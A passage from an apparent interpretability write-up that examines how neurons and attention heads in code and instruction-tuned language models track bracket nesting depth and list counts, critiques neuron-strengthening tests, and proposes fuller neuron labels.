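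The test can therefore classify a neuron as unreliable even if it encodes the count perfectly. Suppose a neuron's activation equals the number of closers needed, $k$, and each unit of activation adds $t$ to the score of the token with $t$ closers. On its own, it favours `))))` every time. Now suppose other components always subtract $t^2/2$, whatever the prompt. The total score is $kt - t^2/2$:

| Closers needed | `)` | `))` | `)))` | `))))` |
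|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.5** | 0 | −1.5 | −4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | **2** | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4 | **4.5** | 4 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 6 | 7.5 | **8** |

The model always answers correctly, and all its information about the count comes from this neuron. Yet by the accuracy test, the neuron is right on only one task. Multiplying its activation by 1.5 would cause errors. When two closers are needed, `)))` would score 4.5 and `))` only 4, so the model would output `)))`. The poor results from strengthening neurons therefore don't show that the neurons lacked the count.

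Rai and colleagues also considered only neurons whose output vectors rank a closing token among the top or bottom 50 in the vocabulary. This filter could easily exclude a neuron that supplies nesting depth to a later attention head.

These models clearly contain reliable heads, but the evidence that unreliable components overshadow them is less direct. Strengthening the right contributions would help whether the opposing ones are too strong or the right ones are too weak, so weakening the unreliable components would be a better test. The prompts also vary little. Within each task, only the three-digit number changes, and nesting depth always equals the number of opening parentheses.

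The earlier paper *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (Miller, Rai and Yao, 2025) found a head in CodeLlama-7b that seems to have the right information but use it badly. The paper compared head 0 in layer 30 with head 24 in layer 27, both of which attend mainly to the innermost function call that is still open. The layer 30 head promotes the right number of closing parentheses, but the layer 27 head always promotes `))`, which helps when two are needed and hurts when three or four are. Wen and colleagues showed that attention patterns are weak evidence of what a head computes, so the layer 27 head may not contain the count.

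### Do these failures share a cause?

The September 2026 study by Ait Hou and colleagues is useful here because it gave seven instruction-tuned models the same 1,300 prompts. Each prompt asked for the number of items in a bracketed list of 3 to 15. The models made different mistakes:

| Model | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Gemma 2 27B | A nearby even number when the true count is odd |
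| Qwen 2.5 72B | A weaker form of the same error |
| OLMo 2 32B | A few middle-sized numbers, such as 8, 9 and 11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Numbers that are too low |

Qwen 2.5 32B was right on all 20 lists of ten common words but on only one of the 20 lists of eleven. Given the first digit of "11", the model assigned a probability of 0.885 to "2" as the next digit and 0.111 to "1".

Every model did better on lists of random strings than on lists of common words, even though the random strings had about four times as many tokens, so long or awkward tokenisation doesn't explain the errors. The count was usually readable at the answer token. On prompts the models got wrong, a probe on the last layer was right 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. However, the common words in these lists are mostly single tokens, so the probe may partly measure length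 in tokens.

If the same late fault caused the odd-to-even error in every model that makes it, one repair should work in all of them. Ait Hou and colleagues tried multiplying the output of one late MLP block by −0.5. They chose the block using half of the errors and tested the change on the other half. It fixed 20% of the errors in Qwen 32B and 25% in Qwen 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 27B. An earlier test on only eight Gemma errors had suggested about 69%, but selection can greatly inflate such a result.

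Even in Qwen 32B, the repair fixed 84 answers and broke 182 others. The researchers also tried adding the difference between the average activations for the right count and the wrong one. At best, this fixed 28% of Gemma's errors, but it lowered Gemma's accuracy on lists the model had counted correctly from 100% to 35%.

The pattern of errors was also a poor guide to whether the block repair would work. The researchers predicted almost no benefit in Mistral Small 24B, but the repair fixed 28% of the errors. So although many of these models have a readable count and go wrong late, their errors don't seem to share a single cause.

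Asking the model to list the items before giving the total worked much more widely, raising accuracy to at least 97% in Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo 32B. The items in those lists are distinct, so the model can number them as it writes. For identical items, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* found that reasoning typically didn't help in 77 models that can run with reasoning on or off. A written number helps less if nothing in the text shows which item it belongs to.

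### What a neuron's label should add

A neuron's label should therefore list separately what its activation tracks and what its output does. For a choice between `]]` and `]`, the direct effect is the neuron's own term in the formula for the lead. Ait Hou and colleagues use this kind of calculation to find the neuron in a block that most strongly opposes the right digit, so that they can patch only that neuron. A neuron that acts through a later head can have zero direct effect, so the label should also report the total effect of patching in another count.

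The extra entry for neuron A could read, with invented numbers: "Directly favours `]]` by 0.02 at depth 2; patching in depth 1 lowers the model's preference for `]]` from 1.0 to 0.9." Even with effects this small, the neuron's activation could follow nesting depth almost perfectly. The label should list these effects separately for prompts that the model gets right and wrong, because a neuron with the correct depth may favour the right ending in both cases without changing the answer in either.
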